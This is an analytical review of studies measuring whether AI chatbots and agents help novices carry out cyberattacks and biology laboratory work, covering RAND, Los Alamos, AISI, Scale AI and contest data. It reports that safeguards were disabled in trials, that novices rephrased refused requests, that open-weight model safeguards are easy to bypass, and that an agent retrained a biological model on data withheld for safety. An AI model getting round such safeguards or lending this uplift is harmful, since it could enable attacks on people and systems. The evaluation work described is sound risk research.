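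A simpler explanation is that opening questions in hacking exercises are often easier than later ones, and chatbots have generally been better at easy questions. AI would then help most at the beginning even if it neither taught nor motivated anyone. The comments and autonomous runs in Meta's study fit this explanation, though they concern a much older model. Researchers could test it with a chain that opens with a hard question and continues with easier ones. If the difficulty explanation is right, the gain would move to the easier questions, whereas onboarding should still help people at the start.

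The later questions on the harder chains may also have been too difficult to reveal any effect, which is called a floor effect. If none of 40 novices completes a chain, their true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. AI could therefore have raised the success rate from 1% to 6% even if nobody in either arm finished. *Principles and Guidelines* lists floor and ceiling effects among the things researchers should consider when interpreting a result's practical importance. Because few people finished the harder chains, the results on them can't show whether execution uplift was zero or just small in absolute terms.

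RAND's own interpretation includes motivation, which can have different sources. Participants knew whether they had AI, so a novice who had looked forward to using it and was then told to work without it might have given up at the first confusing error message. The early gap would then partly measure disappointment in the control arm, which real attackers without AI would have no reason to feel. Random assignment cannot prevent this, because people react after they learn which arm they are in. Records of how long each person worked and how many later questions they attempted would help, because if AI made novices more persistent, they should have attempted more of the later questions even when they failed them.

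The claim about basic skills needs separate evidence, because a person can answer a question correctly with a chatbot's help and learn little. Schachner and Wachter cite a study in which programmers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar software library learned less of the new skill than those who worked without it. A short test without AI at the end of the day would show whether RAND's novices had learned anything they could use later in the chain.

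The result on the easiest chain is also harder to explain if AI only helped novices get started, because the 18-point gain is in the share who completed the whole chain. If AI helped only with the opening question, and half of those who passed it finished the chain, AI must have raised the pass rate on that question by 36 points. If only a third finished, the rise must have been 54 points. Gains that large are possible when beginners would otherwise not know where to start, but a smaller gain on the opening question with some help afterwards would produce the same total.

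A more direct test would randomly assign novices to use the chatbot only for the opening questions, only for the later ones, throughout, or not at all. Those who started without it could receive the opening answers when their time for that part ran out, so that everyone attempted the later questions. The benefit would be onboarding if early access alone improved performance on the later questions, and execution uplift if only later access did. With 157 people, each group would have about 39, so the trial would again detect only large effects unless it used many short questions instead of a few long chains.

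Until someone runs such a test, the simpler explanation for the early gain is that the early questions were within the chatbots' ability. This changes the forecast, because better models should then help further along the chain. The same RAND team later had an AI agent solve every one of these challenges in under an hour.

The explanation also affects what developers should do. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers prevent models from enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. If the danger comes from helping beginners get started, safeguards would have to cover introductory questions, which students ask too. If it comes from helping with the hard steps, developers could leave most introductory help available and focus on requests to exploit a particular system.

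## Correct advice and manual skill in the biology laboratory

An operator attacking a computer can often run a chatbot's command exactly as written. A person at a laboratory bench has to carry out each instruction by hand and judge by eye whether the result looks right. Many commentators on biosecurity therefore believe that the need for tacit knowledge is a barrier to misuse, and that a chatbot does not make up for a lack of training.

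### The argument from tacit knowledge

Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, makes the case in detail. It comes down to four claims:

1. Laboratory work needs manual skill and judgement that written instructions leave out.
2. People acquire these through long practice, usually under a mentor, and text cannot replace that.
3. Novices can already find correct instructions, so lack of skill is what stops them.
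4. A chatbot mainly supplies text, so it adds little.

Most of Olvera's evidence concerns the need for skill. A student can need more than 50 attempts even to move small amounts of liquid accurately. A protocol may call for gentle handling, but how gentle depends on the material, the tool and how long the sample has been standing. Contamination is a particular hazard because stray organisms multiply. A beginner in an improvised laboratory might have cultures fail for weeks without learning why.

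Olvera's main historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to inexperience with the specific work. However, one of the mistakes the essay lists was starting from a harmless strain, which is an error of knowledge rather than manual skill. The case shows that money and general expertise may not be enough, but it doesn't establish how much of the failure came from missing skill and how much from missing information.

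A reader who has worked with DNA commented that the essay slightly exaggerates the difficulty. In this reader's experience, most materials require only basic coordination and familiarity with the tools, and Aum's incompetence was unusual. Olvera also limits the argument to the present, expecting that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually do much of the skilled work.

The claim that novices already have correct instructions needs more attention. Published protocols exist for most of the relevant techniques, as Olvera says, but a beginner still has to choose one, fit it to the materials at hand and notice when it doesn't apply. A chatbot that did these things well would help a novice even if it taught no manual skill.

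### How long basic skills take to learn

The term "tacit knowledge" covers both a steady hand and a virologist's intuition. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, sorts such skills by how long they take to learn. It estimates that simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to carry out a whole protocol in order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions, or to diagnose a failure that no manual describes, can take years.

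These estimates draw on the essay contributors' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, not on a trial. Jia and colleagues support them by noting how many people have the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. These figures suggest the skills are common, but they don't measure how fast someone could learn them alone, since most of those people had teachers.

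If tacit knowledge is a barrier to misuse, it is a barrier only for people without training. A graduate who can already do the bench work may lack only advice, which a chatbot provides. Jia and colleagues go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so expert judgement could be hard to acquire and yet unnecessary. Trials with harmless materials can test how quickly novices learn those skills, but not whether the skills would be enough to cause harm.

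In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten volunteers, all beginners, a few days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and half also had OpenAI's o1 model. Both groups received the same equipment and everything else the procedure required.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Five of the six failures came on the second day. Those who failed could try again, which raised the totals to four with AI and three without. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product.

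The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but also with no uplift. If the model had made no difference, the AI arm would still have had a first-attempt lead at least this large by chance in about one in four trials. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt, and gave brief guidance before second attempts. The final totals in both arms therefore reflect some human coaching.

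Three of the five people without AI finished the procedure, which counts somewhat against the idea that bench work requires a long apprenticeship. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the task, since a procedure that most of the control arm can finish leaves AI little room to help. They add that, because of the experts' help, the control arm's success is not a true measure of the task's difficulty.

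In early sessions, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could process video and speech. It often told volunteers to press a red button on devices that had no red button. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading text. Using o1 in text form seemed to solve the problem, but its answers were so long that sorting through them slowed people down.

Anthropic ran a similarly small laboratory study in 2025. It had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. With so few people, neither pilot could distinguish a moderate benefit from no benefit.

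### Five tasks in eight weeks

The trial by Hong and colleagues was about 15 times the size of the Los Alamos pilot and much longer. From June to August 2025, its 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main result depended on the core series of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

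Participants received goals but no protocols, and their only training was in safety and in using language models. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could repeat a task as often as they liked. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a poor result.

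Two coordinators who had no part in scoring or analysis collected the samples, and the team mixed the samples across arms before testing, so the scorers did not know who had used AI. After the trial, but before learning who was in which arm, the researchers lowered the threshold for success at virus production to match what their own staff could achieve. They therefore could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either arm.

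Few people in either arm succeeded at all three core tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low rates to the tasks' difficulty, the compressed timetable and the participants' inexperience.

The results for individual tasks are more informative. AI users had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm. This 13.5-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance in a one-sided test for benefit (P = 0.059), and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +29 points. The researchers also made no adjustment for having tested several task results.

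Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without. Excluding people based on what they did after randomisation can unbalance the arms, but the bias here is probably small because the exclusions were nearly equal, 13 with AI and 12 without. AI users also needed fewer attempts, which fits with their finishing about six days earlier.

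The pooled estimate, a 1.42-fold benefit (interval 0.74 to 2.62), also favors the AI arm, which led at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. That arm began more of the tasks and reached more of the milestones the researchers had set in advance, except in virus production, where it was slightly behind. On this evidence, mid-2025 chatbots most likely give novices a modest benefit, and a large one is unlikely.

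### What people learned from text and video

The trial supports the claim that laboratory work takes manual skill. So few participants measured liquids accurately enough at first that, on the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for moving on to the other tasks. They also let participants move on if they still fell short after ten days.

The trial gives much less support to the claim that manual skill requires a mentor. Without a teacher or a chatbot, more than half of the control arm learned to keep human cells alive and growing. Biologists usually regard this work as dependent on tacit knowledge, because it requires clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues say the control arm did much better than anticipated, although their sample-size calculation had assumed a success rate of 53%, very close to the actual rate.

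Video was one source of that skill. Both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single language model, and the AI arm kept watching videos throughout. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey laboratory technique better than text does. This is consistent with Olvera's view of the limits of text, but it weakens the barrier, because anyone can watch a demonstration online without joining a laboratory.

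The ranking may also slightly understate how helpful AI was. Participants rated each model separately but rated YouTube as a whole, so credit for AI's help could have been split among several models, leaving each one below YouTube. Participants in the AI arm used language models more often than any single internet resource.

Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so harder work alone does not explain why the AI users became less convinced.

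Cell culture showed the clearest gain from AI access, even though it was the task that relied most on manual skill. Transcripts show that participants got step-by-step instructions for it. A novice with a clear plan may spend fewer sessions deciding what to do and more practising, so written advice could help people learn a manual skill faster without teaching the skill itself. The models could in principle have judged the cells' condition from photographs, but the number of images that people uploaded did not predict success, and two in five AI users uploaded none.

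DNA assembly was the only task in which AI users had a lower success rate than the control arm, although its first stage is a puzzle that people can solve entirely on a computer. In the transcripts, the models often recommended the wrong DNA and materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the control arm but were no more likely to request the right ones. The models of the time thus seem to have helped more with a manual task than with one that begins on a computer.

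### How wrong designs looked like clumsy hands

In DNA assembly, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces would fit together and by what method, then do the work at the bench. On the original count, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 finished. This looked like strong support for the tacit-knowledge argument, since 44 people apparently had what they needed but failed at the manual work.

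*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that undermines this reading. The analysts used participants' laboratory notebooks to record which design each person used in their last attempt. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones.

| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | People |
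|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong DNA | 27 |
| Used the right DNA with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable design but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had a design that could not have worked however skilled they were. Only 29 people reached the bench with a workable design. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count.

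Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate because the people who failed at the design stage might also have failed at the bench. Participants' own choices during the trial affected which 29 had a workable design, and someone who patiently checks a DNA design is probably also careful with a sample. If the other 31 had received a workable design and matched the 41% rate, about 13 more people would have succeeded, raising the AI arm's total from 12 to 25. At half that rate, the total would have been 18.

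Counting only the last attempt also pushes the estimated success rate at the bench upwards, in two ways. First, a participant might start with a workable design, spoil the sample twice, wrongly blame the design and switch to a bad one. The notebook would then show a design failure, although the original trouble was manual. Second, participants who succeeded must have used a workable design in their successful attempt, so all 12 of them appear among the 29. A count based on each person's first complete attempt would show whether the result depends on this choice.

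Models frequently gave incorrect answers in the transcripts, but a wrong design could also have resulted from a participant ignoring a correct answer, asking a vague question or leaving out DNA sequences that the model needed. At this stage, bad advice could therefore account for no more than the 31 unworkable designs, and it probably accounts for fewer.

These counts cover only the AI arm. Wrong designs could explain the lack of uplift, as distinct from the low success rate, only if they removed an advantage that the AI arm would otherwise have had over people who worked without a chatbot. The original paper found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but that measure has the flaw identified in the reanalysis. Recoding the control arm's notebooks in the same way would make the comparison fair.

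Even with these limits, the reanalysis is good evidence against the claim that novices already have correct instructions and lack only skill, since many lacked correct instructions, at least for DNA assembly. But 17 people failed despite having a workable design, so manual work was still a serious obstacle. Neither explanation fits the remaining 17 well, because they never requested materials. Some may have dropped out or spent their time on the other tasks.

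Better models can fix design errors most directly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The older models also handled poorly written prompts much worse, which matters for novices because they often do not know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This forecast is reasonable for DNA assembly but less informative about the core sequence as a whole, which also depends on virus production and on cell culture, where advice was already fairly good.

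The improvement in the models' answers is also a different kind of evidence from trial results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can spot errors inserted into published protocols. Spotting those errors does not directly show that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed.

### A fourfold gain on the computer

Novices did far better with AI in a study that involved no bench work. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI, worked with SecureBio and university researchers on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In the study, 57 novices attempted eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

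The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were all also available in the eight-week laboratory trial, so a difference in model generation cannot explain why the gain was so much larger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The intervals seem consistent with this, since the one for the laboratory trial's pooled estimate ends at 2.62 and the one for this estimate begins at 2.63. But this estimate is for answers to problems and the laboratory trial's is for finished laboratory tasks, so the gap between them does not measure the tacit-knowledge barrier.

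Part of the gap probably comes from who formulated the question. Participants in the computer-based study received a written question from an expert, which they could give to a model almost unchanged. Those in the laboratory study had to work out what to ask. Choosing the DNA was also digital work, yet AI users showed no advantage in requesting the right materials.

The study's design may also have enlarged the figure. Ten participants without a scientific background did most of the written questions, alternating between working with AI and working without it. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did a single long task in one condition. Most participants who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers. The paper cites this as a reason to trust that they did not cheat, but the pay arrangement also gave them little reason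 to persist with a hard question when they had no AI. In one task, the design probably reduced the measured benefit of AI, because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, which left less for a model to add.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult AI or colleagues, while the novices had ample time. The result shows what novices can do with a model and enough time, but not that they have caught up with experts.

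The models often did even better without the novices. Participants evidently failed to get the models' best answers or replaced good answers with worse ones. Letting the model work alone avoids this loss on a written test, but laboratory work requires a person at the bench.

### The AI Security Institute's laboratory studies

UK AISI has reported better results for novices, but in much less detail. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that novices in internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. Those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

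The report does not give the number of participants, the tasks, the success rates or the results of any control arm, so the finding is not evidence of uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 42 of the 76 people without AI successfully grew human cells. Someone reporting on that group alone could have written, just as truthfully, that novices can succeed at hard laboratory work when they have the internet.

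The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret. Persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, and someone whose experiment is going well has more stages to ask about than someone who has given up. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between model use and success in cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the interval is wide enough to include a benefit of the kind AISI describes.

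AISI gives firmer numbers for written work. Non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with a group using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the AI group at 54%, or 2.7 times the rate.

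UK AISI describes using a wet lab to check its grading of protocols, although the news report also gave the impression that it had tested this gain there. It graded protocols on a ten-point scale, on which a score below five means that something essential is missing, and then tested selected AI-generated protocols in the laboratory. This makes the grades more credible, because a protocol that was feasible on paper was at least sometimes feasible in practice. It does not show that the non-experts could have carried out the protocols they wrote.

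A result in the same report fits the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis. Models could by then find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, but they still struggled to complete a whole design. For example, they put the parts in the wrong order. A novice relying on such a model in 2025 could have received fluent, detailed help and still taken an unworkable design to the bench.

Developers still rely heavily on written exercises of this sort. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection asked a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Some used its new model, Beam, and others used an existing rival, Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a working protocol would need. Beam gave less help than Kimi K3 by this measure, though the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection acknowledges that the exercise did not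 capture laboratory skill or troubleshooting, and says that its wet-lab trials, meant for more capable models, are at an early stage.

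## What the human adds when an AI agent does the work

The operator of an AI agent mainly supervises it, rather than carrying out its advice as a chatbot user would. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), a paper by the developers of the hacking framework CAI, describes a shift from AI-guided humans to human-guided AI. Users of an earlier tool, PentestGPT, had to run the programs it suggested. CAI runs them itself and makes human oversight optional.

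Many chatbot users had already stopped making most of the decisions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) recorded how people used an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest. Most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command fully before running it. During the contest, the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the user sending back the output was 23 seconds, and users almost never rejected a command after reviewing it. Someone who works this way is slowly passing commands and output between the AI and the computer, so using an agent instead saves time and loses little judgement.

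### What the operator still supplies

Someone has to give the agent a goal. In a test that AISI reported in December 2026, agents had to gain administrative control of the systems in the research part of Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only this objective. Similarly, a model can reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability, by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". Stating such a goal takes no technical skill, though choosing a worthwhile target may take some knowledge of the victim.

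The operator also needs a model that won't refuse the task. OpenAI reserves the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals for approved security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Operators can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that these trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks and that their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

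AISI's ranges have started with the intruder already having initial access to the network. Outside a test, the human operator may also have to obtain that access, for example by buying a stolen password, or find an agent that can.

The remaining contributions are setting up the agent, judging its work and helping it when it gets stuck. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, describes a weekend project that involved all three. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, supervised Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. The agent's task was to retrain an existing biological AI model on data that the model's developers had left out for safety reasons.

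The agent needed some guidance to install software on the rented computer. Lukosiute then gave it too small a disk and had to relaunch the machine, which left the agent with no memory of its earlier work. She told it to keep notes for later sessions. After the restart it did not repeat a correction it had made to the data, and she did not notice. Righetti and colleagues say that Claude did all the hard parts, which seems fair, but someone without an engineering background might never have got it running. The missed correction shows how hard it is to supervise work in a field one doesn't know.

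### RAND's second test of its challenges

After its trial with chatbots, the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the original trial, almost nobody had finished the harder chains in eight hours, even with a leading chatbot. The researchers gave the agent little guidance, included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts, and stepped in only to work around programs that had stopped responding.

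The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but three things changed at once. The models were newer, the AI ran the commands itself, and researchers replaced the volunteers. RAND could separate the effects of these changes by running its 2025 models as agents and giving the 2026 models to new volunteers as chatbots.

The runs were also not entirely independent. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a warning about real systems whose owners have only partly repaired a breach. Some of the recorded times and costs may therefore be lower than a fresh attempt would need, but even if the true costs were ten times higher, the whole set of challenges would cost less than $200.

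### From the agent's success to a novice's

RAND's title for the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, goes beyond what the team tested. The researchers operated the agent themselves, recruited no new novices and had no new control arm. Their conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Claude Code can solve the challenges.
2. The operator needs no knowledge of hacking.
3. A novice can install Claude Code and connect it to the target.
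4. A novice can get it going again when it stalls.
5. It will cooperate with a novice as readily as it did with the researchers.

The runs establish the first premise without a control arm, because the agent either found the hidden strings or did not. They also support the second, since the prompts were simple. But the people who wrote the prompts had designed or studied the challenges and knew each had a solution. A novice who sees no progress after 40 minutes might give up on an agent that was about to succeed, or tell it to try something else.

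RAND acknowledges that the third premise does not hold for everyone. Sperisen and colleagues limit their claim to people who "can install Claude Code" and say some non-technical users may still find this daunting. They expect the barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the installation. The fourth premise is harder to meet than it sounds, because a beginner has to tell whether a program has stopped or is just slow.

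The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the people with AI in the original trial encountered refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. Inexperienced users may also provoke more refusals. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, people with little or no experience of using AI for security problems made up about half of the participants, but 91% of the refusals occurred in their chats. One of them had asked for a target's social security number. An experienced user would probably have described the exercise and asked for help with a technical step.

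There is still a good case that the conclusion holds for many novices. RAND's volunteers had eight hours, and the agent needs less than one, so a novice would have seven hours left to install it, rephrase refused requests and restart failed attempts. Novices also tend to give an AI the whole task. The most common approach in the contest was to paste in the full challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". This often failed with an assistant that left the user to run the commands, but an agent needs little more than such a prompt.

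The inference also holds under quite pessimistic assumptions. Suppose that 70% of novices get the agent running, 80% of those get it to cooperate, and 90% of those cope with any stalls. About half of all novices would then finish a challenge that almost none finished with a 2025 chatbot. Even if only half succeeded at each stage, 12.5% would finish. It is therefore reasonable to believe that agents have put these particular challenges within reach of many novices, though nobody has measured how many.

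Measuring it would not take a large trial. If 5% of the control arm and 50% of the agent arm finished a chain, 20 to 25 people in each arm would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. RAND already has the challenges and knows how novices fared on them with chatbots. The researchers would need to leave the installation to the participants and give no help when the agent stalled.

### A contest between people and agents

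Tang and colleagues' study of a contest, from IBM and the university William & Mary, is the closest published study to a comparison of people using AI with agents working alone. The contest's 17 challenges were new, so the models could not have seen published solutions. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest. They could use an assistant with a choice of Anthropic models. The researchers separately gave the challenges to four agent programs, each run with three of the same models, and allowed each pairing of program and model up to three attempts per challenge. The table shows how many challenges each pairing solved.

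| Agent program | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time for less than $100, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have come third. Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompts, and the context they left out, often limited results more than the models' reasoning did. Similarly, in Scale AI's biology study, models alone often outscored the novices who used them.

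Second place overstates how well the agents did in general, because it describes only the best of 12 combinations of model and program. Half of them solved three challenges or fewer. An operator who picked the wrong program would have done badly even with the strongest model, which solved 12 challenges in one program and 3 in another. The researchers chose the combinations and ran them on the same challenges, so they can attribute such a large gap to the software with some confidence. The better programs let the model install tools and type commands freely, while the weaker ones restricted it to a fixed set. Choosing the agent is therefore part of what an operator contributes, although a novice who picked the popular coding tool would have chosen well.

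Opus 4.1 was one of the chatbots in RAND's human trial, where hardly anyone finished the harder chains. As an agent inside Claude Code, it solved 8 of these 17 challenges. The tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that part of the improvement RAND saw came from letting the model run its own commands.

The findings about people are harder to interpret. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, and someone who has solved ten of these has practiced hacking as well as prompting. The contest also did not assign anyone to work with or without AI, so its results cannot show how much the assistant helped.

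Novices sometimes gave the assistant the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This succeeded only 13% of the time. The approach may be poor, but a low success rate is also to be expected because people mainly repeat a request after failing a challenge. One participant with no experience in any of the subjects asked the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas, used the answers in the next request and finished with the second-highest score among the complete beginners. This participant said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

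Tang and colleagues also asked the developers of the proprietary agent to return to the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and giving hints. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, on a computer without one. A person experienced in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished form) told it to study the code instead. That person also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and later prompted the agent to search more of the code.

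These hints probably did help, because the agent had used up its budget on an obstacle that a person could recognise at once. But nobody gave the agent an extra attempt without hints for comparison. If it had a 20% chance of solving each of the five challenges in one more unaided attempt, it would have solved at least two about a quarter of the time. The helper was also an expert, so the result supports the view that a skilled person can improve an agent's work, but it doesn't show that a novice could.

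### Teams that chose to bring an agent

Hack The Box, the company whose challenges Meta used, has published much larger figures. The analysis of its NeuroGrid contest, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges held in November 2025, covers 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall and 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams.

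Teams chose whether to use an agent, so none of these ratios measures what AI added. Suppose that half of the human-only teams were casual entrants with a 20% chance of solving at least one challenge, and half were serious teams with a 72% chance. Then 46% of human-only teams would solve at least one. If only serious teams connected an agent, 72% of the AI-assisted teams would succeed even if the agents contributed nothing. Self-selection on this scale could explain almost the whole gap.

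Arithmetic also partly explains why the gap between AI-assisted and human-only teams narrows at the top. If the best human-only teams solved 59% of the challenges, a perfect score would be only 1.7 times theirs. And if the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the figure for AI-assisted teams comes from six teams.

One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The human-only group was eight times as large, so if AI had made no difference, the overall winner would have come from that group about 89% of the time. Group size could therefore explain the result, which Hack The Box presents as a sign that expertise still matters.

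News reports differed on what the contest showed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) suggests that weaker teams did worse with AI, although the advantage in solve rate was greatest among lower-ranked teams. The headline fits the speed figures better, since AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average but several times faster at the elite level. Those averages leave out teams that solved nothing, so they have the same bias as other comparisons that include only finishers.

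NeuroGrid also did not separate people supervising agents from agents working almost alone. The organisers describe the AI-assisted teams as having human oversight, but the $50,000 prize went to CAI, whose developers say it can operate without human intervention. Without a record of what each operator did, the results cannot show how much of a team's success depended on its people.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (August 2026) gives figures from a later contest. Agent accounts appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but submitted only 4.2% of all correct answers. Hack The Box acknowledges that the presence of agents on high-ranking teams does not prove that they improved performance. The agents may also have contributed more than their share of answers suggests, because a person can submit an answer that an AI found. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*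 (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the strongest teams had already adopted agents. Hack The Box sells training to security teams, so its conclusion that people remain essential suits its business.

Schachner and Wachter followed one student at the University of Klagenfurt, in Austria, who used an early version of the CAI framework. She tried many strategies and spent little time on each, which gives some idea of what a novice does when an agent handles the commands. Unlike most novices, she had a co-author who already knew the framework and its developers.

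RAND's original trial was the only one of these comparisons between people with and without AI to assign the AI at random, and it used chatbots rather than agents. No published hacking trial has randomly assigned people to work with or without an agent.

### When an agent succeeds without help

AISI's December results make the need for such a trial less obvious. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not planted any route for the models to find. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, and AISI had not previously seen models do this in its ranges.

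One view is that results like these make human trials unnecessary in cyber. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate starts at about 74%, so a human operator could add at most about 26 percentage points and quite possibly nothing. Testing an agent alone is also much faster than running a human trial. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). RAND ran its human trial from September to January and published it in May, by which time newer agents could solve its challenges alone.

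The opposing view is that people still affect how much an agent achieves, so its score when working alone does not describe any real attacker. AISI's technical report partly supports this view. Zorz notes that, according to AISI, a person steering the agent could improve the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its own staff had connected the agents to the range.

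A mistake in the range's set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively started with an attacker's foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents starting outside the network separately from agents starting with a foothold. Obtaining the foothold is one of the operator's main contributions, and it will still matter unless agents also succeed from outside.

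Both views are partly right, because an operator's success depends on both the chance of getting a cooperative agent to work on the target and the agent's chance of success from there. An autonomous run measures only the second. If 30% of novices get the agent working and it then succeeds 95% of the time, about 28% of novices will succeed overall. Improving the agent further could add at most 1.5 percentage points, whereas easier installation or weaker safeguards could more than triple the overall success rate.

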